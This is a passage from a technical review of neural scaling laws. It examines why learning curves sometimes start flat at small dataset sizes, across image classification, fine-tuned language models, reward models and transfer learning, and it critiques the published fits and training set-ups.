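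| Task | Possible answers | Smallest training set | Average examples per answer | Plateau reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 1,000 | 1,000 images | 1 | Yes |
| Next-word prediction | 10,000 | about 1 million words | about 100 | No |
| Next-character prediction | 98 | about 100,000 words | several thousand | No |
| Jet generation | 32,768 | 6.4 million tokens | about 195 | No |

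The average number of examples per answer is only a rough guide, because some answers are much easier to learn than others. But the three tasks without a plateau all began with far more data per answer than the ImageNet experiment, so they are weak evidence that language, or token prediction in general, lacks a flat start.

The jet curve can also be mistaken for a flat start. Its loss falls only from about 7.58 to 7.19 while the data grows more than a thousandfold, so the curve looks nearly horizontal on a plot of total loss. It is flat because the loss is close to its floor. Plotting the chance level and the estimated floor with the data shows the difference.

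### Image reconstruction and drug response

Image reconstruction also lacks a visible flat start, probably because each image contains many training targets. In *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction*, Klug and Heckel (2023) trained networks to remove noise from photographs, using 100 to 100,000 images, and to reconstruct MRI brain scans from incomplete measurements, using 50 to 50,000 images. In both tasks, quality improved fastest when there was little data, and the gains slowed after a few thousand images.

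Klug and Heckel found that about 100 images were enough to train a decent denoiser. A denoising network has to predict every pixel, so even 100 images provide a very large number of training targets. They also added fresh random noise to each image every time the network saw it, which gave the network more varied examples from a small dataset. When they kept the noise fixed, small training sets gave worse results and the curve became steeper.

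In the same paper, a simulated linear denoiser does have a small-data region. Each training example is a single vector, and the signals lie in a 10-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space. As in the sphere example, the model has to find a few useful directions among many useless ones. The two results are compatible because 100 such vectors contain far less information than 100 photographs.

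The plateau is clearer in drug response prediction, though mainly in a weak model. In *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines*, Partin and colleagues predicted how strongly a drug inhibits a given type of cancer cell. They trained gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on subsets of four datasets. With the software's default settings, all four curves had a visible small-data region, where the errors also varied widely between random splits of the data.

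They excluded this region by eye and fitted a power law with a floor to the remaining points. R², the share of the variation that a fit explains, was at least 0.99 on every dataset. The fit describes the later part of the curve well, but it isn't evidence of where the flat part ends, because they chose that boundary before fitting.

The default trees were also the weakest of the four models. On the full training sets, tuned trees and two neural networks had errors 8 to 42 per cent lower. For these stronger models, Partin and colleagues began the fitted range at 20,000 to 100,000 samples, based on where the default trees had left the small-data region. The fits therefore do not show whether a stronger model would have left that region earlier.

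What counts as a small dataset also varies greatly between tasks. Partin and colleagues needed thousands of samples to see the different regions. They contrast this with earlier work by Mukherjee and colleagues, who fitted power laws to eight cancer-related classification tasks with 53 to 280 samples each.

### False plateaus from failed training

Hestness and colleagues used the term "accuracy cliffs" for the training failures that kept some of their models at chance level despite ample data. They warned researchers to decide very carefully when a small dataset is large enough for testing models, but left a method for deciding this to future work.

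Failed training can also distort a curve without leaving the model exactly at chance. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters to reconstruct hidden patches of satellite images. They trained it on six datasets, using the same settings each time, and about half the runs stopped improving after the first 5,000 training steps.

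A power law fitted to all six final losses had an R² of only 0.18. When Wickrema and colleagues removed the stuck runs, R² rose to 0.94. The second fit uses three points, so it is weak evidence for a power law, but the training curves leave little doubt that the excluded runs had failed to optimize. If the runs on the smallest datasets had got stuck instead, the learning curve could have shown a convincing but false flat start.

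Training loss can help show whether a model is stuck in optimization or lacks data. A model stuck in optimization usually fits even its training examples poorly, while one that lacks data can memorize them and still fail on new ones. The plateau may be avoidable in the second case too, because better settings can improve performance on new examples even when a model already fits its training set.

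Settings that work well on large datasets can therefore lengthen a real plateau. Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) showed in *Tune It or Don't Use It* how much these settings matter on ciFAIR-10, a version of a standard ten-class image benchmark with near-duplicate test images replaced. With 50 training images per class, a typical learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's weights small) gave about 46 per cent accuracy, while the best combination gave about 58 per cent. The best settings are easy to miss because they lay close to ones that made training diverge.

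A later benchmark of five small datasets, *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022), found an average gap of about 13 percentage points between default and tuned settings. The tuned networks used small batches, low learning rates and up to about 100 times the default weight decay. Only one of the ten specialized small-data methods tested clearly beat a tuned standard classifier.

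If poor settings reduce accuracy more on smaller datasets, they raise the error at the low-data end of the curve towards chance. The error cannot rise much above chance, so several dataset sizes may have nearly the same error. The curve then has a longer flat part and a sharper corner than it would with good settings.

### The ImageNet plateau after better tuning

This is a particular concern for the ImageNet result. Hestness and colleagues removed weight regularization from their ResNets to find models large enough to overfit each subset. Later results from Brigato and colleagues suggest that small image datasets need especially strong regularization. The training method may therefore have lengthened the plateau below 25 images per class.

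In their 2021 benchmark, Brigato and colleagues tuned standard networks trained from scratch on six small datasets. With 30 to 80 images per class, the networks' accuracy was far above chance on all six.

| Dataset | Classes | Images per class | Chance accuracy | Tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 45.0% |
| ciFAIR-10, everyday objects | 10 | 50 | 10% | 58.2% |
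| CUB, bird species | 200 | 30 | 0.5% | 71.4% |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 10 | 50 | 10% | 90.3% |
| ISIC 2018, skin lesions | 7 | 80 | 14.3% | 67.2% |
| CLaMM, medieval scripts | 12 | 50 | 8.3% | 75.3% |

An earlier paper reported only 26.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with the same type of network and number of images per class. The two results come from different random subsets and training procedures, but Brigato and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to poor tuning of the published baselines.

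More elaborate methods did even better. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues, 2025) reviews a series of competitions that banned pre-training and outside data. The winning team in the ImageNet competition combined five types of model, used heavy data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, and reached 78.7 per cent accuracy.

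The organizers supplied 50 images per class for training and another 50 for validation, and some entrants trained on both. *2nd Place Solution for ICCV 2021 VIPriors Image Classification Challenge* (2022) describes merging the two sets for the final comparison, and *A Strong Baseline for the VIPriors Data-Efficient Image Classification Challenge* (2021) describes the benchmark as having 100 images per class. The winning entry may therefore have used up to twice as much training data as the ImageNet result in the table.

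A rough calculation shows how far better training might move the plateau. Hestness and colleagues found that better model designs lowered the learning curve without changing its exponent. Suppose that the top-1 exponent of −0.309 also applies to these later models. Extending the power law backwards from each result gives the number of images per class at which the error would reach 100 per cent, close to the chance level of 99.9 per cent:

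- About 19 images per class for the published baseline with 26.4 per cent accuracy.
- About 7 for the tuned network with 45 per cent accuracy.
- Less than 1 for the competition winner, whether it trained on 50 or 100 images per class.

The first estimate is close to the original threshold of 25, and the others are well below it. All the estimates are rough, because a real curve flattens before it reaches chance, and nobody has shown that the exponent stays the same with heavy augmentation. Hestness and colleagues left the effect of augmentation to future work.

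The threshold of 25 images per class is therefore probably not a fixed property of ImageNet. The results at 50 images per class do not show whether a well-tuned model would still have a visible plateau at one or two images per class. To test this directly, researchers could retune the model at every dataset size, starting from one image per class, and plot accuracy as well as error so that early progress is visible.

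## Flat starts when pre-trained models are fine-tuned

Fine-tuning curves start at the zero-shot loss instead of at chance level. The main evidence on their shape comes from Lin and colleagues, who published every measured loss for 90 of these curves. About a quarter of the 90 start clearly flat, and another quarter barely steepen.

### Thirty models on three tasks

Lin and colleagues chose 30 openly available language models released between 2019 and 2023. Most have between 100 million and 7 billion parameters, although the smallest, T5-small, has only 60 million. The set includes several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Cerebras-GPT, along with models from Google's T5 family and Meta's BART family. They fine-tuned each model separately on three tasks:

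- WMT19, translating English sentences into Chinese.
- Gigaword, writing a headline for a short news text.
- FLAN, following many kinds of instruction, such as solving an equation or judging whether one sentence implies another.

For each task, they drew random training sets, doubling the size from 200 examples up to 1,638,400. They searched over four learning rates and three batch sizes, trained each model three times with the chosen settings, and averaged the results. The loss is the cross-entropy per token of the target text.

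Repeated runs gave similar losses where the researchers reported the spread. GPT-2 fine-tuned on 200 FLAN examples had a loss of 4.386, with a spread of 0.0016. Doubling the data lowered the loss by 0.098, about 60 times the spread, so the model was learning even in this nearly flat part of the curve.

### How many of the curves start flat

The table shows three of the curves at dataset sizes that are each eight times the previous one. All three models have a loss of about 2.7 after training on 200 examples, but the curves then take different shapes. Switch-base-8 is a Google model related to T5.

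| Training examples | LaMini-GPT-1.5B, WMT19 | GPT-2, Gigaword | switch-base-8, Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.742 | 4.147 | 20.602 |
| 200 | 2.710 | 2.691 | 2.672 |
| 1,600 | 2.580 | 2.429 | 2.124 |
| 12,800 | 2.327 | 2.099 | 1.726 |
| 102,400 | 1.451 | 1.777 | 1.430 |
| 819,200 | 0.913 | 1.508 | 1.206 |

The translation loss of LaMini-GPT-1.5B falls by 5 per cent as the fine-tuning set grows from 200 to 1,600 examples, and by 37 per cent as it grows from 102,400 to 819,200. GPT-2's headline loss curve bends only mildly, with falls of 10 and 15 per cent over the same ranges. For switch-base-8, the falls shrink from 21 to 16 per cent, so its curve gets shallower from the first measurement after fine-tuning.

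All 90 curves can be sorted similarly, by comparing the log-log slope over the first eightfold increase in data (200 to 1,600 examples) with the slope over the last (204,800 to 1,638,400).

| Task | Last slope at least 3 times the first | 1.2 to 3 times | Less than 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 9 | 19 | 2 |
| WMT19 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Gigaword | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| All | 26 | 40 | 24 |

Two of the 26 curves in the first column, those of OPT-6.7b and the multilingual model mGPT on WMT19, stay shallow throughout. Their losses fall by only 13 and 16 per cent while the data grows 8,192-fold. The other 24 start shallow and then steepen. The first eightfold increase in data lowers their loss by 5 to 11 per cent, and the last by 22 to 40 per cent.

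The cut-offs of 3 and 1.2 are arbitrary, and other choices would move some curves between columns, but the difference between tasks is too large to depend on the exact values. Comparing only the two ends of each curve also misses curves that steepen in the middle and then level off, such as the Cerebras-GPT-2.7B curve on WMT19.

Lin and colleagues report that models enter the power phase earliest on Gigaword, later on WMT19 and last on FLAN, and they take this as the order of difficulty. GPT-2 follows this order. On Gigaword, its slope is already more than half its final value at the start of the measured range. The slope passes half its final value between 3,200 and 6,400 examples on WMT19, and between 6,400 and 12,800 on FLAN. The amount of target text does not explain the order, because Gigaword has the shortest targets, with an average length of 8, compared with 12 for FLAN and 40 for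 WMT19.

They also report that stronger pre-trained models enter the power phase earlier. On FLAN, this holds within two model families. For the four sizes of Cerebras-GPT, from 111 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the last slope is 3.9, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 times the first. For the four sizes of OPT, from 350 million to 6.7 billion, the ratio is 2.9, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.0. But in the GPT-2 family, the ratio is about 4 at every size.

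### Flat stretches near the zero-shot loss

Most flat starts lie close to the zero-shot loss. In 21 of the 24 clearly flat curves, the loss after training on 200 examples is less than 20 per cent below the zero-shot loss. On Gigaword, where no curve is clearly flat, it is at least 31 per cent below the zero-shot loss for every model.

A finite starting loss can explain this pattern. On Gigaword, the flat region near the zero-shot loss probably ends before 200 examples, so it might be visible with a training set of 10 or 20 examples.

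The three exceptions are BART models on WMT19. Their losses dropped by 22 to 50 per cent over the first 200 examples, then stayed nearly flat for several doublings of the dataset. A finite zero-shot loss does not explain a flat stretch that far below it. These curves are steep, then shallow, then steep again, which none of the formulas with a single bend can fully describe.

### What the fit errors show

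Lin and colleagues fitted the rectified law and the vanilla law to every curve. They measured each fit by its root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the loss, where 0.01 corresponds to about one per cent of the loss. The average error was 0.007 for the rectified law and 0.036 for the vanilla law.

Averaging their individual results by task shows where the difference comes from.

| Task | Rectified law | Vanilla law |
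|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 0.006 | 0.037 |
| WMT19 | 0.012 | 0.063 |
| Gigaword | 0.005 | 0.011 |

The vanilla law is worst on translation, which has the most clearly flat curves, and nearly adequate on headlines, which have no flat curves. It fits FLAN better than it fits WMT19, even though Lin and colleagues rank FLAN as the hardest task. This does not quite match their explanation that a harder task has a later transition and therefore a larger error.

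The rectified law lowers the error by less than 0.002, or not at all, on 24 of the 90 curves. Twenty of these are among the 24 curves that steepen little or not at all. The better average fit therefore comes from the curves that steepen, and the old formula fits the others about as well.

The fits must also have left out the zero-shot losses. Microsoft's Phi-2 had a translation loss of 1.857 before fine-tuning and 2.272 after training on 200 examples. The rectified law can only fall as data increases, so it cannot pass near both points. Even the best falling curve fitted to all of Phi-2's losses would have an error of about 0.038, but the reported error is 0.010.

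The starting loss in the fitted law is therefore extrapolated down from 200 examples, and it can be far from the model's real starting loss. For mT5-large on FLAN, the law fits with an error of only 0.003, although the measured zero-shot loss is about eight times the loss at 200 examples. This makes it harder to interpret the constant D_l as a measure of what a model knew before fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues report the losses and fit errors for every curve but not the fitted values of D_l or the exponents, so readers have to refit the data to get them.

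A few translation curves bend more abruptly than the rectified law can fit well. The slope for LaMini-GPT-1.5B is −0.05 between 6,400 and 12,800 examples and −0.22 over the next doubling, then stays between −0.20 and −0.25. The law's error on this curve is 0.015, about twice its average error. M4 or the BNSL might fit better.

The largest error, 0.041, probably comes from a faulty data point. For GPT-2-xl on WMT19, the table of results lists a loss of 1.278 at both 204,800 and 409,600 examples, then 0.896 at 819,200. A copying mistake or a failed run would explain this better than a real plateau so late in the curve.

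### Signs of poor training at both ends

Four of the 30 models, including Phi-2, had a higher translation loss after training on 200 examples than before fine-tuning. Phi-2's loss stayed above its zero-shot level until it was trained on somewhere between 1,600 and 3,200 examples.

Imperfect training hid a flat start in Phi-2's curve. If each point is the lowest loss available at that dataset size, including the zero-shot loss, the curve stays level at 1.857 until roughly 2,000 examples and then falls. The published curve, which leaves out the zero-shot loss, starts higher and falls from the first doubling of the dataset.

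The limit on training could also have caused some of the flatness. Lin and colleagues allowed at most 20 passes through the data, with early stopping. With 200 examples and their smallest batch size of 64, one pass takes four updates, so a run has at most 80. With 12,800 examples, it can have 4,000. A model may therefore have stayed near its zero-shot loss because it received so few updates rather than because it had so few examples. The same limit applied on Gigaword, where losses fell sharply, so 80 updates are enough to change a model a great deal. It is less clear whether they are enough for translation, but training for more passes over the same 200 sentence pairs would show whether they are.

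Some of the largest models did surprisingly badly. With 200 examples, OPT-6.7b had a much lower translation loss than OPT-350m (1.987 compared with 3.117), but with 1.6 million examples its loss was much higher (1.738 compared with 0.881). The OPT models share a tokenizer, so their losses are comparable. A model 20 times as large should be able to learn at least as much from the same data, so the training settings probably did not suit OPT-6.7b. Its straight, shallow curves on WMT19 and FLAN may then reflect poor training on large datasets as much as prior knowledge, which weakens the evidence that larger models leave the flat region sooner.

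BART-base's translation loss falls sharply between 6,400 and 12,800 examples, from 2.787 to 2.330. Its loss on Gigaword has a similar drop between the same two sizes, from 2.391 to 2.021, but the slope there is about −0.09 on both sides of the drop. Although the translation drop looks like the end of a flat region, a change in training settings between the two sizes is a simpler explanation, because two unrelated tasks are unlikely to have a threshold at exactly the same number of examples.

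### The loss value of 2.2

Lin and colleagues observed that almost all their models were in the power phase once the test loss fell below 2.2. They connected this with Du and colleagues (2024), who reported that emergent abilities (skills that small models lack and larger ones suddenly show) also appear when the loss is below 2.2. Lin and colleagues suggested that language models may learn in two distinct stages, but they could not explain why the threshold is 2.2.

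The match is probably a coincidence, because the loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If a model assigns a translation a total loss of 220, the loss per token is 2.2 when the tokenizer splits the translation into 100 tokens, but 1.1 when another tokenizer splits it into 200, although the prediction is equally good. On a logarithmic axis, halving every loss moves the whole curve down but doesn't shift the bend sideways. The number of examples at the bend can therefore be informative about learning, but the height of the bend depends partly on the tokenizer.

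The 30 models used several tokenizers, which has a large effect on WMT19 losses. After training on 200 examples, T5-small has a loss of 1.251 and mT5-large has a loss of 2.841, even though mT5-large is 20 times the size and learned from text in 101 languages, including Chinese. T5's vocabulary covers English and a few other European languages, so its tokenizer probably replaced most Chinese characters with a single "unknown" symbol, which is easy to predict. The Switch models share this vocabulary. Five of the six WMT19 curves with little or no steepening come from T5 and Switch models, so those five may be weak evidence about translation.

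Several curves also contradict the rule directly:

- OPT-6.7b and mGPT on WMT19 are below 2.2 from 200 examples onwards. Their losses then fall by only about one per cent over the first eightfold increase in data, and their slopes become several times steeper later on.
- T5-small on Gigaword starts at 2.078, also below 2.2, and its slope doubles over the measured range.

A curve can also straighten before the loss falls to 2.2. GPT-2 on FLAN has a loss of 3.27 at 25,600 examples, and its slope stays between −0.13 and −0.16 from there on. On Gigaword, switch-base-8 starts at a loss of 2.67, and its curve is steepest at the start. Many of these curves straighten near 2.2, but that value is not a reliable threshold for other tokenizers or tasks.

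### Reward models below 2,000 comparisons

A clearer threshold appears in reward models, which score a language model's responses. Developers usually train them on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, then use the scores to train or steer another model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much of this comparison data reward models need.

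The reward models started as pre-trained GPT-3-style models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, with an added output that produces a single score. Because human judgements are expensive, a separate reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. In each pair of responses, the one this "gold" model scored higher counted as better. The dataset contained 100,000 such comparisons, of which 10 per cent were kept for testing.

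The language models were pre-trained, but their new output had not been trained to rank responses. The loss therefore started close to chance, which is ln 2, or about 0.693, for a choice between two responses.

Reward models of every size had a loss close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not start improving with substantially less data, even though the sizes span a factor of 1,000.

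Gao and colleagues also ran the kind of control needed to interpret the fine-tuning curves of Lin and colleagues. They suspected that the small datasets allowed too few training updates, so they compared four passes over one dataset with a single pass over four times as much data. The extra passes made no difference to the final gold score, while the extra data improved it substantially, so the models in this experiment needed more examples, not just more training.

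They were less sure that the threshold is independent of model size. That result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and they warned that it might be an artefact of their set-up.

The loss also changes little when a model becomes slightly better than chance. A well-calibrated model that picks the better response 55 per cent of the time has a loss of about 0.688 if it is equally confident about every pair. At 60 per cent, the loss is 0.673, only 3 per cent below the loss at chance. A reward model could therefore learn something useful from 1,000 comparisons without much change in its loss. But Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in the gold scores of responses chosen or trained with these reward models, so this effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

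### A smooth curve for newer reward models

More recent reward models show no such threshold, although the experiment was not a close replication. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters was used in place of a human judge.

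They used each trained reward model to pick the best of N responses, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. This peak reward grew smoothly with the number of comparisons M. The formula a + b√(log M) explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation across model sizes, with and without noise in the preferences, and they reported no threshold.

The experiment could have missed a flat start for two reasons. Each fit uses ten points spaced evenly in √(log M), so only about three of them lie at or below 2,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also tested only log M, √M and M as alternatives, and none of these has a flat region, so the comparison could not have favoured a formula with one.

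Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts. The batch size was also 600, so the first model on the curve had made only one update. Along this curve, the variety of prompts and the amount of training both grow with the amount of data.

Peak reward can also rise where the loss curve still looks flat, because it responds to slight improvements that barely change the loss. Suppose a reward model's scores and the gold scores are normally distributed, with a correlation of only 0.1. The model would pick the better of two responses about 53 per cent of the time, and its loss would be less than one per cent below chance. Yet using it to pick the best of 8,192 responses would raise the average gold score by nearly 0.4 standard deviations.

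The models themselves may also differ. Qwen3 models were trained on far more text than the GPT-3-style models of 2022, and they may need fewer comparisons to learn a preference. Researchers could separate these explanations by plotting the newer models' pairwise loss between 100 and 5,000 comparisons, drawn from many prompts.

### Fine-tuning curves without a plateau

Other fine-tuning studies fit an ordinary power law plus a constant and report no flat start, some of them with only a few hundred examples. The smallest datasets appear in Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, who predicted the scores that critics gave to wines from the text of their reviews. With s labelled reviews, the variance of the prediction errors followed

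11.06·s^(−0.318) + 2.17,

with an adjusted R² of 0.999. The measurements ran from 250 to 5,000 labels, a range in which many of the curves of Lin and colleagues are still nearly flat.

The wine curve began to fall well before 250 labels. Predicting the average score for every wine would give an error variance of about 10, judging from the reported accuracy of sample averages. At 250 labels, the fitted variance is 4.1, already three quarters of the way from this starting value to the floor of 2.17. If the formula held for even smaller samples, the variance would reach the starting value of 10 at about three labels, so any flat start would lie below that.

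The learning problem was also easier. In their main experiment, Ye and colleagues used a fixed language model from OpenAI to turn each review into a list of numbers and trained only a small network on top. That network had to predict one score between 80 and 100, whereas a translation model has to produce a whole sentence.

The exponent is uncertain despite the very high R². When Ye and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, 95 per cent of the estimates lay between 0.25 and 0.53, although the curves barely changed. The fit is good evidence that the curve has no plateau between 250 and 5,000 labels, but weak evidence for any particular power law.

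The smallest training sets were larger in image classification. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, pre-trained small vision transformers on ImageNet images and fine-tuned them on 5 to 100 per cent of four other datasets or subsets. Error rate and cross-entropy both followed a power law plus a constant. The fitted exponents for the amount of fine-tuning data were 0.33 to 0.59 for error and 0.39 to 0.60 for cross-entropy.

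Five per cent of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, is 25 images per class. Hestness and colleagues saw networks trained from scratch on ImageNet leave their plateau at the same number per class. A pre-trained network should need fewer images to leave it, so the range Yang and colleagues studied probably starts with too many images to show a flat region.

The best-controlled example comes from search. In *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, Fu and Zhan (2026) fine-tuned BERT language models to match questions with the passages that answer them, using 5,000 to 320,000 question–passage pairs. They trained each model until its test loss started to rise, then recorded the minimum loss. This largely removes the concern that models with little data were undertrained. For one model size, they also tried several learning rates, and the minimum loss hardly changed.

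For that model, BERT-Medium, the average minimum loss fell from 1.108 with 5,000 pairs to 0.463 with 320,000. The slope between neighbouring dataset sizes steepens from −0.19 to about −0.21, then stays between −0.21 and −0.23. The slight steepening at the start could be the end of a flat region, but it is no larger than the variation between learning rates. Across all model sizes, Fu and Zhan found nearly straight lines on log-log axes and a fitted floor of zero.

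Their smallest dataset, with 5,000 pairs, is again far from the start of the curve. Random guessing among the right passage and the 256 wrong ones used in training would give a loss of about 5.5, five times the loss at that size.

| Task | What the researchers trained | Training examples | Measure | Flat start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, headlines, instructions | 30 language models | 200 to 1,638,400 | Cross-entropy per token | Clear in 24 of 90 curves |
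| Reward model, 2022 | GPT-3-style models | Up to 90,000 | Pairwise loss | Below about 2,000 |
| Reward model, 2026 | Qwen3 models | 600 to 300,000 | Peak gold reward | None reported |
| Wine scores | Small network on fixed text features | 250 to 5,000 | Error variance | None |
| Image classification | Small vision transformers | 5 to 100% of each dataset | Error rate, cross-entropy | None reported |
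| Passage retrieval | BERT models | 5,000 to 320,000 | Retrieval loss | None |

These results are consistent with the flat starts in translation, because the wine and retrieval curves begin after the models have made most of their possible improvement. The same may be true of the Gigaword curves. The number of examples alone does not show whether a dataset is small, since at 250 examples the wine model has nearly finished learning while GPT-2 has barely begun to learn Chinese. A better guide is how far the loss at the smallest dataset has fallen from its starting value, which readers can check only if researchers report the starting value.

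## Explanation one: the model already knows part of the task

Lin and colleagues attribute the pre-power phase to what a model learned in pre-training. A large general corpus contains some material relevant to the task, so pre-training is equivalent to having trained on some amount of task data. While the fine-tuning examples are few compared with that amount, they add little to what the model knows and the loss barely moves. Once they exceed that amount, the loss falls along a power law.

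The constant D_l in the rectified law represents how much the model already knows about the task. Lin and colleagues expect it to depend on the model's expressive power, the size of the pre-training corpus and the difficulty of the task.

### How many examples the stock is worth

Lin and colleagues call D_l the "pre-learned data size". The law adds D_l to D^β, so the equivalent number of examples is D_l^(1/β) rather than D_l itself. Training on that many new examples halves the reducible loss. In the worked example, D_l = 40 and β = 0.5, so the number is 40², or 1,600.

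If pre-training had given the model the equivalent of 1,600 examples, fine-tuning on D more would leave it with 1,600 + D. The excess loss would then be 80/√(1,600 + D), which is a shifted power law. The rectified law takes the square root of D before adding, which gives 80/(40 + √D). With 100 new examples, the denominator is 50, the square root of 2,500, so they reduce the loss as much as 900 would under the shifted law, and the first example alone reduces it as much as 81 would.

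Lin and colleagues describe D^β as the information that D examples provide, so they add the new information to what the model already has, rather than adding numbers of examples. This assumes that new examples don't overlap with what the model learned in pre-training and give it as much information as they would give an untrained model. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has already learned part of the same task. Treating prior knowledge as a stock of examples would fit the shifted power law more naturally.

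### Effective data transferred

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of measuring the benefit of pre-training in units of task data. It compares two models of the same size, one pre-trained and then fine-tuned on a dataset of size D_F, and the other trained on the task from scratch. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the amount of task data beyond D_F that the model trained from scratch needs to reach the same loss.

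"Scaling Laws for Transfer" measures D_T, the amount of Python data that pre-training is worth, by comparing transformers trained from scratch on Python with transformers fine-tuned on it. The fine-tuned models were first pre-trained on English text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each fine-tuned model, the paper uses the from-scratch curve to find how much Python would give the same loss, then subtracts D_F, the amount of Python used for fine-tuning. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pre-training on text was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as the fine-tuning data.

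For models pre-trained on text, the results followed

D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38,

where N is the number of parameters, excluding those for vocabulary and word position, and data is in characters. With the mix of text and code, the constant was 210,000 and the exponent of D_F was 0.096.

By this formula, D_T grows slowly as fine-tuning data is added. Doubling D_F raises D_T by 13 per cent after pre-training on text and by 7 per cent after pre-training on the mix. When the fine-tuning set is small, D_T makes up nearly all the effective data, so doubling the set after pre-training on text increases the total by only about 13 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a model trained from scratch. The fine-tuning curve is therefore shallow at first, with a slope about 0.18 times that of the from-scratch curve at the same loss. If the formula continued to hold, the slope would steepen towards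 the from-scratch value once D_F outgrew D_T.

This is a second way for the curve to start shallow, and it doesn't require a finite starting loss. The formula even gives a D_T of zero with no fine-tuning data, and Hernandez and colleagues note that it can't handle this zero-shot case. The formula holds only where D_T is much larger than D_F, so it doesn't describe the bend. With far more data, their small pre-trained models did worse than models trained from scratch, an effect they call "ossification".

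Lin and colleagues considered this study's smallest training set too large to show the pre-power phase, but Hernandez and colleagues give its size as 100,000 tokens, not 100,000 samples. That is about 49 of their training sequences, or roughly 1,400 WMT19 sentence pairs if the reported sentence lengths are in tokens. Many of the translation curves are still nearly flat at that size, so it was small enough to show a flat start. But training on small datasets ended before the learning rate finished its initial rise, so this end of the curve is less reliable.

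*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) later reused the measure. It estimates a model's total effective data in one domain as the amount of data from that domain plus a power of the amount from all other domains.

### The rectified law on synthetic mathematics problems

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied the rectified law to training data written by other language models. They generated 7.4 million mathematics problems with answers and trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on subsets of 100,000 problems or more. They measured the models' error rate on MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

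The law fitted the curves of all three models. For the two larger models, Qin and colleagues also tested it on the full dataset of 4.5 billion tokens, which they had left out of the fit. They report that it accurately predicted the measured error rates, which were 40.0 per cent for the 3B model and 28.7 per cent for the 8B model. An ordinary power law with a floor fitted the 3B model's curve poorly and predicted its error rate on the full dataset badly. Qin and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned some mathematics in pre-training, and take the result as support for including D_l.

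As in the original fine-tuning fits, the law was compared only with one that cannot start flat, so the comparison is weak evidence for the meaning of D_l. Each fit also used at most six points to estimate four constants, so the floor is uncertain. Extrapolated to 4 trillion tokens, the law predicts 84.4 per cent accuracy for the 3B model and 83.2 per cent for the 8B model, although the 8B model was well ahead at every data size reported for both.

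### A positive D_l without any prior knowledge

Models trained from scratch can also start flat, so a flat start does not require pre-training. The linear classifier in 100 dimensions begins with no knowledge of its task, yet with the crude learning rule it needs about 440 examples to halve its excess error. Its D_l is therefore about 440 even though it has no prior knowledge, so D_l does not measure prior knowledge.

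Rearranging the formula for the starting loss gives D_l = B/(L0 − E), which is positive whenever the starting loss is finite, so even a network with random weights has a positive D_l. Pre-training would explain at most the difference between the D_l of a pre-trained model and that of the same network trained from scratch.

Lin and colleagues also estimate D_l from the curve it is meant to explain. A flat start produces a large estimate of D_l, which is then used to explain the flat start. This reasoning is circular even when the fit is good, because the formula would fit equally well whatever D_l was taken to represent. An independent estimate would have to come from something other than the shape of the fine-tuning curve.

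The method of Hernandez and colleagues compares the pre-trained model with separate from-scratch runs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) similarly converts losses into effective data by inverting the scaling law of a reference training method. The estimate can depend heavily on how researchers draw the reference curve between measured points. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026), a study of networks that approximate physics simulations, the estimated gain from pre-training for one task was 2.8-fold, 3.3-fold or 4.8-fold, depending on the method used to draw the curve.

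### Stronger models should bend later

The explanation also makes a prediction about where the bend occurs. Writing n for the equivalent number of pre-learned examples, D_l^(1/β), the inflection of the rectified law is at

D = n · (L0/E)^(1/(2β)).

In the worked example, the inflection is at 1,600 × 3, or 4,800 examples. If a stronger model had twice the D_l and the same B, β and E, its starting loss would be 2 instead of 3, and its inflection would be at 12,800 examples. More prior knowledge lowers the starting loss but delays the transition, because it takes more new data to outweigh what the model already knows.

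This explanation conflicts with the order that Lin and colleagues report, in which the curve bends earlier for stronger models and later for harder tasks. Pre-training should have taught a model less about a harder task, so under this explanation the curve should bend earlier for harder tasks. Lin and colleagues do not discuss the conflict.

Without the fitted values of D_l and β, the best available check is how much the D_l term improves each fit. The table shows how much lower the rectified law's error is than the vanilla law's on FLAN, with each family's models ordered from smallest to largest.

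| Model family | Reduction in fit error, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | 0.051, 0.041, 0.015, 0.0003 |
| OPT | 0.040, 0.014, 0.002, 0.0002 |
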